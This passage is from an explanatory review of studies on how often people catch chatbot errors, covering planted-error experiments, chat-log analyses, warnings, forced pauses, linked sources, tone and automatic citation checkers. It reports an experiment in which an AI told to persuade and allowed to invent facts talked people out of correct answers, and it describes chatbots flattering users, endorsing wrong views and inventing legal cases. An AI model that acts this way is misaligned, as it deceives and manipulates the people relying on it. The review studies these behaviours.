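- In the travel task, the careful group pasted text one to three times a minute and sometimes edited it afterwards. The others pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs.
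- In the quiz, careful participants read the chatbot's ranking and then ordered the objects themselves. The others went back to the chatbot for each object, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds.
- In the summary task, careful participants made small changes to particular sentences, while the others moved large blocks of text and checked them roughly, if at all.

The fifth pattern, which covered nine people in the quiz, appeared only among those who overrelied. They paused, typed and deleted, and asked the chatbot follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" Then they accepted its reply. One participant told the chatbot why they disagreed and reported that "it convinced me". These people had noticed a problem, but they checked it by asking the chatbot that had made the error. Results from Jones and colleagues suggest that this is risky. Across all their conditions,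 42% of students who discussed a question with the AI adopted its wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the one-line message.

These patterns are weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons. Liu and colleagues did not assign anyone to read first or paste less, so the careful participants may simply have been more motivated. The scores for the summary and travel tasks are also based on the number of planted errors in a person's final text. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs carries over more errors almost automatically, and someone who writes a short summary may leave out an error without noticing it.

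### Whether the puzzles are a trap

Shaw and Nave chose puzzles that mislead people even without AI, and their chatbot gave the answer people were already inclined to believe. The 20% catch rate is therefore probably lower than it would be for errors that look odd. Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients, for example, caught about a third of the planted errors. But the puzzles alone can't explain why accuracy was 14 points lower than in the group without a chatbot.

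The other experiments did not rely on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Few people have a strong hunch about which vehicle a character drives in a little-known Italian comedy, but participants who could ask a chatbot hardly ever declined to answer. Jones and colleagues instead tested people on a question they had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Without feedback, between 38% and 48% still switched to the wrong answer after discussing the question with an AI. However, the researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do on purpose. They had also picked questions that people got right only about half the time, so some of the confident correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

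### Low stakes

Participants in these experiments risked a few cents or nothing, and people might check more carefully when a mistake could lose them their job or harm their health. Results from the paid groups show that money matters, but stakes of 10 or 20 cents can't show the effect of large ones. Marcoccia and colleagues say the effect of larger stakes, or of stakes involving a person's reputation, is unknown. The lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings risked much more and still did not look the cases up, but lawyers who did look up such cases don't appear in court records.

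Shaw and Nave may also have made errors harder to catch by telling their online participants not to use outside help. Ordinarily, people can search the web or ask a friend. Liu and colleagues allowed web searches in the travel task, so their study is the closest to ordinary use in this respect. Participants in the film experiments worked online too, but the researchers did not record whether they looked anything up.

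### Too many errors

An unusually high error rate could inflate the catch rate by making people suspicious, but this seems to happen only when they find out about the errors. Jones and colleagues ran an experiment without feedback in which the AI was right about all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it disagreed with every student, and it won over 90%, 88% and 89% of them. (This question was the one students felt least sure about, which made them easy to persuade.)

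The high error rate therefore probably did little to inflate the 20% catch rate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where participants got no feedback on their answers. It is more likely to have inflated the 42% catch rate in their third experiment, where feedback repeatedly showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a quiz experiment, reports that far fewer people were misled. Teams whose first answer was right were misled only 1.7% of the time, and teams missed 3.9% of their chances to get help from the AI. The 1.7% is a share of all the times a team started out right, including those when the AI was also right, so it is much lower than the share of wrong AI answers that teams accepted. Teams also settled on an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have helped them resist. When two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams were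 misled rose above 10%.

### When trusting the chatbot is reasonable

People who usually get good answers from a chatbot can sensibly choose not to check each one, even if they sometimes accept a wrong answer. They save time and may be right more often overall. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested people with an AI that was right 75% of the time and found that people made more correct decisions in the conditions where they followed it more often.

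The same was true of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. People with that chatbot solve about 51% of the puzzles, the average of 71.0% when it is right and 31.5% when it is wrong, compared with 45.8% for people alone. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was wrong one time in ten, they would solve 67%. The chatbot would have to be wrong about 64% of the time before it lowered their score. These figures apply only to people who are bad at the task without help, as most people are at these puzzles. Someone who can solve nearly all of them alone has much less to gain from the chatbot and more to lose.

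Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational. Shaw told Dolan (2026) that the key issue is calibration, or knowing when AI is helping (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*). He recommends that people who want to keep their skills form their own answer first, then use AI to challenge it.

To rule out this defense, Marcoccia and colleagues chose a chatbot that was nearly always wrong, since nobody benefits from relying on such a tool. Participants did rely on it, to their detriment. But they did not know it was unreliable, and they received no feedback that would have revealed this. Someone who has had good answers from chatbots for years may reasonably expect one to know the color of a football shirt. The participants' rise in confidence from 30 to 76 is harder to defend, because they mostly could not answer the questions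 themselves.

People also trust AI before they have any evidence about it. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. On the first question where the adviser disagreed with them, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants and human advisers persuaded 50%. Nobody had told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with GPT-5 later guessed that it was an AI.

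People can also give good advice too little weight. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which participants relied too much on their own judgment, even after the researchers told them how good they and their adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible result when the adviser was excellent. Telling everyone to trust advice less would therefore have made these participants do worse.

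## How often users check in everyday chat

Ordinary chats have no planted errors, so researchers can study how carefully people read a chatbot's answers only by asking them or looking at records of what they did. People say they check often, but the records show much less checking. The records do miss some of the checking people do.

### What people say they do

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users. When asked to select all the kinds of output they always verify, 68.0% chose factual content, 51.6% chose numbers and 47.7% chose work-related output. Only 8.5% said they rarely verified anything. On a separate question, 67.3% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it.

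Pyae recruited these people through technology-oriented online communities and did not pay them. About 70% were students, three quarters came from computing or engineering, and two thirds used a chatbot every day. They have probably heard more than most people about chatbot errors, so their habits may not be typical.

Because the question used the word "always", the answers may also overstate how often people check. Checking sounds responsible, and Pyae acknowledges that people may have given the answer that looks good. Someone who verifies only the facts that matter might also tick the box. The 68.0% is a share of people, so it doesn't show what share of answers they checked.

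People who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say they double-checked (the correlation was 0.01). Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people follow whether or not they trust the system. But if many people claimed to check because they thought they should, that would also weaken any link between trust and checking.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American AI users. Most said they checked answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting sources, and they decided what to check based on the situation.

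*Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a comparison of people seeking information with ChatGPT and with Google, reports only three instances of participants verifying information against another source, two of them by the same person, and four of participants relying on what they already knew. It has a separate category for entries in which participants said they intended to verify something but didn't.

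### What people write back

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to label 489,283 messages that people sent directly after a chatbot's answer. The messages came from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly. In 368,644 cases, the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases.

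The 28.7% includes both questions and disputes, whether or not the user was right. If a chatbot writes that applications close on Friday, "Where does it say that?" and "The notice says Monday" both count. Many of the questions only asked the chatbot to confirm or explain its own claim. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels a language model gave to questions and disputes, but nobody measured how many the model missed.

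Much of the doubt was concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned or disputed about 71% or more of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) fell into this group more often than those that began with a writing task (5.2%).

Huang studied what prompts people to object, using 1,777 WildChat replies to a chatbot that had clearly disagreed with, or explicitly endorsed, a position the user had stated. Huang counted a reply as pushback if the user doubted or rejected what the chatbot wrote, or insisted on their own position. Users pushed back in 20.5% of cases after a disagreement and 8.2% after an endorsement. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether the chatbot's position was correct.

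| What the chatbot did | Pushback when judged correct | Pushback when judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users pushed back about 12 percentage points more often when the chatbot disagreed with them, whether it was right or wrong, but only about five points more often when it made an error. When the chatbot agreed with a user's view that the judge considered wrong, nearly 88% of the users who replied did not object, which is unsurprising because they already held the view. One user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. The chatbot agreed, and the user repeated the argument. The user could have caught the error only by finding the mistake in their own reasoning.

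The result about correctness is less certain than the one about disagreement. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, labeled about 150 of the disagreements. Users had pushed back in 13.8% of the cases it labeled correct and 26.6% of those it labeled incorrect. By that measure, people noticed errors more often. The judges' "incorrect" label also covered unwarranted objections and refusals, which are easier for a user to notice than a false fact.

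The 20.5% figure is probably too high for disagreements in general, because Huang selected very clear ones. In a random sample of 50 disagreements, only 8% to 10% of users pushed back. The main figures also leave out users who did not reply, and users left somewhat more often after a disagreement.

Counting pushback also misses users who search the web, ask a colleague or don't use the answer. In a chat log, a user who looked up a claim, found it false and moved on to the next question looks the same as one who believed it. Biswas and Lin's category for accepting an answer includes both.

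### Failures that nobody complained about

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often people object to bad answers. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 100,000 English conversations from WildChat for the study and labeled 62,557 of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The user's reaction made the failure visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed.

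The 12% is not a catch rate. Many of the failures were not false answers, since the category included replies that misunderstood what the user wanted. In the most common type, the "walkaway", the conversation ended abruptly and without explanation. Some of those users may have caught the problem and left because of it.

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the chat could not contain a complaint about the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a complaint fell to 50%. Biswas and Lin needed a user reply to label, so they left out single-message conversations and the last answer in longer ones. That last answer may often be the one a person acts on.

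Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models, including GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. But the people who wrote the messages never saw the new answers, so they could not object to them. The test is good evidence that newer models fail less often, but it doesn't show whether people still overlook their failures.

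### Finished documents and charts

Anthropic analyzed 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of them and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, according to an AI classifier. Anthropic also compared the conversations in which Claude produced finished work, such as a document or a program, with the rest.

| What users did in the chat | With finished work (1,209 conversations) | Without (8,621 conversations) |
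|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Noticed that Claude might lack context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |

Users who asked for finished work gave more instructions but examined the result less, at least in the chat. Anthropic suggests that polished work may lower people's guard, that they may test it elsewhere, or that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface.

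The 8.7% is a share of all the conversations, including those with no facts to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 real conversations and found factual claims in only 12. If the same proportion held for Claude, users would have checked facts in about a third of the conversations that contained any. This is a rough guess, because the two groups of users and their tasks were different. Anthropic also excluded single-message chats, in which users can't question the model's answer.

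Nine of the 12 replies that made factual claims contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Users did not always notice them, and two users chose the reply with the most mistakes from the options they saw. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up.

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training or professional experience in making charts to explore data about films or cars with ChatGPT. The participants were 18 to 30 years old, and 14 were students. One task was to show a film investor which genres usually perform better. ChatGPT made 178 charts over 60 sessions, and three researchers with experience in chart design examined them.

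The charts had an average of 1.89 design flaws each, most often missing units, unsuitable labels or truncated axes. Twenty-two charts were unusable and another 20 were hard to get anything from. The participants still rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 and their confidence at 3.73. One participant, whose charts averaged 2.4 flaws, called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand".

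Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data, each by a different person, usually by asking ChatGPT for its method or equations. Other participants had doubts but did not try to verify the data. One told the researchers that ChatGPT can "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong".

Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over time, but the trends ran in opposite directions because ChatGPT had used the average for each year in one chart and the total in the other. It often made such choices without mentioning them, so asking about the method could have mattered.

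Participants wrote down 11 false conclusions, ten of them from charts with serious problems or poor design. They had to record three to five conclusions per session, so roughly 4% to 6% were false. This is much lower than the flaw rate suggests, since a reader can understand a chart correctly even if a label is missing. The researchers counted only attempts to check that appeared in the chat, so they would have missed anyone who compared a chart with the data file without saying so. The participants also had nothing at stake, and more checking might not have helped with flaws they did not know how to recognize.

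### Clicks on sources

Browsing records can capture some of the checking that chat logs miss. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on 900 American adults who let an app track their browsing in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits.

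Google called Pew's method flawed and its searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Pew reconstructed what people saw by running each search again in April, and some summaries may have changed by then. It also collected at most three of each summary's sources, so it would have missed clicks on any others. But checking would be common only if these problems hid most of the clicks.

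The comparison between 8% and 15% is weaker evidence. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word, such as "who" or "why", and far less often for searches of one or two words. People who type a question may need only a short answer, whether or not they see a summary. About two thirds of all searches ended with the person going elsewhere on Google or leaving without clicking a result, and some of these people may have checked the summary with another search.

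People look at sources more often in chatbots, at least when taking part in a study. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants clicked on ChatGPT's references only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time, though these references drew more attention than any other system's. Satisfaction was mostly above 4.0, even for systems with less accurate references.

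Chatbots also often give users no links to check. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers in their sample appealed to research, experts or another authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. The true share appealing to authority is probably nearer 21%, because the software that detected these appeals was right only about two thirds of the time. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw.

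### Why these are not catch rates

The 68.0% is a share of people, the 28.7% a share of replies, the 8.7% a share of conversations and the 1% a share of page visits. If Pyae's respondents do most of their checking outside the chat, most of them could be telling the truth even if the other three figures are accurate. Pew's figure gives some reason to doubt that people in general check mostly outside the chat, but its participants were different and used a search engine.

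None of these rates measures how many wrong answers people rejected, because that depends on which answers they checked and what they did with the rest. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Its users check 100 answers, a checking rate of 10%, and when they check a wrong one, they find the error 80% of the time. These numbers, like those in the table, are illustrative.

| How users choose what to check | Wrong answers checked | Caught by checking | Rejected without checking | Catch rate |
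|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8% |
| Mostly when an answer looks odd | 40 | 32 | 0 | 32% |
| Mostly when an answer looks odd, and they also know the subject | 40 | 32 | 20 | 52% |

The checking rate is 10% in every row. To calculate a catch rate, researchers would need to know both whether an answer was wrong and whether the user relied on it. The fact-checkers who read 50 conversations knew whether the answers were wrong, and Pew's browsing records contain only hints about whether users relied on what they were told.

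A few projects have begun to link chat logs to what users do outside the chat. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension in their planted-error experiment and found that people who consulted another AI tended to answer more accurately. A chat log would not have shown that they had consulted one.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a pilot project that paired chat transcripts with users' reports of how the conversation had turned out. One participant wrote in a separate note that the chatbot "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time" and mentioned wrong facts and citations. The same person sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. Nothing in the transcript suggested a failure, so a researcher with only the transcript would have concluded that this person had accepted everything. Users can't report errors they missed, so someone else would still have to check the answers.

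Linking chats to users' later drafts, messages or purchases would add the most. It could show whether a false claim ended up in the report a person submitted, and whether someone who left a chat abruptly had dropped the answer or acted on it. But people would have to let researchers see much more of their lives, and those who agreed might be unusual, or might check more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

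## Warnings, sources and other aids to checking

In the puzzle experiments, payment and immediate feedback together raised the catch rate from 20% to 42%. Outside a laboratory, usually nobody marks each answer right or wrong, so researchers have tested aids that designers could build into a chat window or an office routine. A good aid helps people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting many right ones or spending more time than the AI saves. Few of the experiments measured all three effects.

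### Warnings

ChatGPT displays a standard notice that it can make mistakes. In an experiment by Kıyak and others, which Blanchard and colleagues review, the notice made no measurable difference to how readily medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Across the 18 studies in the review, general warnings like this had the weakest and most mixed effects. In another of the studies, information about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Such general skepticism may lead people to reject good answers without helping them catch false ones.

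According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both kinds of task. Students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check ChatGPT's summaries. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the mathematical answers.

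Some students said they already trusted AI to do mathematics. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, wrote that the message was "overridden by competing pressures" and by trust in AI for certain tasks. Checking may also have been harder in mathematics, since a student can compare a summary with the article but may have to redo a calculation. The warning about summaries increased checking, but the experiment by Yazan and colleagues showed that more checking doesn't always catch more errors.

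A warning that identifies where errors are likely can save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 errors, and 60 of those errors are in the 200 answers that summarize a source. Someone who spots 80% of the errors in the answers they check will find about 16 by checking 200 answers at random, but 48 by checking the 200 summaries. These numbers are illustrative, but in a study by Cabrera and others, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. The instruction to store passwords securely, which greatly improved freelancers' code, also specified exactly what needed attention.

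Even a personal warning can fail to prevent another error. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that a precedent he had cited was invented. Scientific American reports that he promised it would not happen again and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

### Forced pauses

A warning is easy to ignore, so some designers make people do something before they can continue. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others, forced pauses reduced overreliance on AI suggestions, but people found the most effective versions the most frustrating.

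Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced pauses on a newer kind of AI output, the plan a system shows before it carries out a request. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or reorganizing meeting minutes. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers used the feedback to judge whether each person had noticed a planted error or found fault with a plan that had none.

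One group had to pick a step in the AI's plan and identify the assumptions behind it. Another had to name the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

People who examined the assumptions accepted flawed work least often. People who answered the what-if question accepted it most often, even more often than those with no prompt. The difference between the assumptions and what-if groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had just clicked the button. The what-if prompt therefore may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The assumptions group also rejected good work least often of the four groups, though these differences could also be due to chance.

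An appendix to the paper appears to contradict these results. It adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and reports accuracy of 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if prompt, which reverses the order in the main results. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent, so the appendix percentages are most likely error rates. That would also explain why the appendix reports higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, where the main results show lower accuracy. If they are error rates, the assumptions prompt cut mistakes from 52% to 33%, but the researchers would have to confirm this.

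In separate interviews with 12 people, the prompts changed what participants looked at. Some had gone straight to the draft, then went back to the plan and the source documents after seeing the prompts. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking, then noticed that the plan assumed the AI had information missing from the source. Another found the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

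Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which prompt reduced overreliance. They rated the combination of both prompts as significantly more helpful than either one alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. They also rated it as more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt.

### Links to the underlying data

Links to sources are supposed to make checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues review a study by Kim and others in which clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to test.

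Yazan and colleagues instructed their chatbot to give links with its answers, but those links accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that puts the evidence next to the claim.

One system analyzes records of what visitors do on a shopping website. Suppose a chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African shoppers on mobile phones abandon their carts. A manager may wonder whether that is a share of all those visitors or only of those who put something in a cart. The manager can check without reading any code by pointing at the number. A panel then shows that 67.3% of the visitors added an item and 36% went on to the checkout, so the difference, 31.3%, is a share of all of them.

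In each of two experiments, 90 people rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the statements, a third also saw the computer code behind them and its results, and a third saw the panel. All the statements were right in the first experiment, but four were wrong in the second. One of the wrong statements was that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the data showed 1,844 times as many.

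| What people saw | First experiment, all statements right | Second experiment, right statements | Second experiment, wrong statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statement and code | 2.44 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statement and linked data | 2.55 | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People with the linked data panel strongly doubted the wrong statements and trusted the right ones as much as anyone did. But in the second experiment, the panel also marked each wrong statement and the mismatch in the data in red. These marks were always correct, so participants only had to believe them. In ordinary use, a second AI would have to find the errors first, and people might believe its mistakes just as readily.

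The group with code is better evidence of how well people find errors on their own, since nothing pointed the errors out. On average, they rated the wrong statements almost exactly neutral, perhaps because more than half of them were beginners at coding or had never coded. In the first experiment, code raised people's ratings about as much as the linked data did, although more than half of that group had just as little coding experience. Some of them may have found the code reassuring without being able to check it.

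The red marks also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Those who saw them rated its overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 among people who saw code, but did not rate its correct statements lower. Law and colleagues measured only these opinions, so it is unclear whether people would have made better decisions with the linked data.

### Confident and friendly wording

A chatbot's tone can influence people even when it is unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs and asked them 60 hard geography questions, half in English and half in French, German or Japanese. For each question, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer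 themselves.

The researchers also used a large set of exam questions to test how often three language models were wrong when expressing strong certainty. The table combines the two results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a very confident reply | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's very confident replies were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
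| Estimated share of very confident replies that were wrong and that people relied on | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two, so it assumes that people would rely on a confident reply to an exam question as often as on one about geography. If everyone who looked up an answer found the right one, people would catch about 34% of very confident errors in English and 21% in Japanese. But participants never saw the answers themselves, so they would have looked up the same share of correct answers as of wrong ones.

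Hedged wording, such as "maybe" or "I think", could show people which answers to check. UC Irvine's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025) reports that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are. Mark Steyvers, who led that research, says developers can train models to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty. Hedged wording helps only if a model uses it more when it is wrong. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, and the other two models, both versions of Llama 3.1, were about equally accurate however certain they sounded.

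Readers also interpret hedges differently from one language to another. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, and GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese too. The same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. A hedge that makes readers look something up in English may therefore have less effect in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues add that models seldom express how certain they are unless prompted, and that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may match their wording to their accuracy better.

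Friendliness had a similar effect in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer. When it was right, their odds were also nearly twice as high, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

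Warmth seems to have made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong, so a cooler tone would probably lead them to reject some right answers as well as some wrong ones. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth had no significant effect on how often people ended up with the right answer, perhaps because some who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

The warm chatbot's users were about as likely as the others to consult other sources. People who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to do so, and that is hard to change by rewording an answer. The difference in tone was also modest, because people rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm.

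### An organization's own adviser

When an answer appears on an airline's or hospital's website, people may reasonably assume that the organization has checked it or will stand by it, and so check it less themselves. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Blanchard and colleagues looked for studies of how people handle errors from an organization's own AI adviser and found few, so most of the 18 studies they reviewed concern related situations, such as product searches, quizzes and medical questions.

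By the reviewers' classification, nearly all of those studies looked at whether people relied on the AI, but only six looked at whether people checked its answers and two at whether they became skeptical. An organization that adds a disclaimer therefore can't tell from these studies whether customers would overlook it, or notice it and still not check.

In the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline's chatbot had given a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible. The customer could have found the error by checking the airline's other pages, but would first have needed a reason to doubt information from the airline's own website.

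An organization can also reduce errors before customers see them by connecting its chatbot to verified documents or having staff review some of the answers. Unlike a disclaimer, these measures don't depend on customers noticing errors.

### Automatic citation checkers

Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues at Princeton, who measured how often ChatGPT models invent cases, also tested how well AI finds false citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appeals court briefs, all filed before 2022 to avoid text written by AI, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what particular cases had decided, most of which were wrong. Several AI systems then checked 390 of the 1,300 items using search tools and a free database of court opinions.

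GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, a measure called recall. Without the search tools it found 58.2%. But only 40.8% of its alerts pointed to a real error, a measure called precision. The F1 score combines the two into one number that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had an F1 score of 55.0%, and a lawyer reading its alerts would find about six in ten false. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 68.8% when running on Opus 4.8. About three quarters of its alerts were correct, but it found only 62.8% of the errors.

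F1 gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms, but for a lawyer a missed error can lead to a fine, while a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to look up a case. A lawyer who is prepared to look up every alert may therefore be better off with GPT-5, despite its lower F1 score.

The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many citations are wrong. About a quarter of the citations in the Princeton test were wrong, far more than in most briefs. The table estimates what a lawyer would see in a brief with 100 citations if 25 were wrong and if seven were wrong. Seven in 100 is close to the rate at which GPT-5.1 invented cases. The calculation is rough because it assumes one alert per flagged citation and the same rate of false alarms in every brief.

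| Checker | Wrong citations | Errors found | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 | 21 | 30 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 6 | 37 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 25 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Code | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

In the brief with seven errors, GPT-5 would cut the lawyer's lookups from 100 to 43 and leave about one error undetected. But 37 of the 43 alerts would be false, and a lawyer who has dismissed a dozen in a row may stop looking them up. Claude Code would produce ten alerts, but a lawyer who checked only those citations would leave three errors in the brief.

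GPT-5 also found many errors that take people more work to catch than invented cases. It found 95.2% of the quotations in which the researchers had replaced a word or two with synonyms, and 83.2% of the misstatements of what a case had decided. It found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because the free sources often lack the official page numbers, which lawyers can look up in Westlaw or Lexis.

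Gaps in the free database also caused false alarms. It lacked 132 of the genuine citations in the test. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of these as errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged about two thirds. A lawyer with a commercial subscription can clear up such an alert quickly, but people representing themselves, who most need the help, often can't.

Checking long documents takes many steps. GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, with a limit of 30, and reached the limit in 29.5% of excerpts. Running out of steps caused more than a third of the missed errors that the researchers analyzed. The excerpts had a median of two case citations, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000. Newer models will probably do better. The Princeton test had no human readers, so it doesn't show how many real errors lawyers would correct after reading the alerts.

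Regular use of a checker may also weaken a person's own ability to check. MIT News describes a month-long study at the MIT Media Lab in which people who relied on AI to verify news got worse at spotting false stories without it. For lawyers, the greater risk is probably that they stop looking up citations the software has not flagged, since looking up a case is a simpler skill than judging a news story and they are unlikely to forget it.
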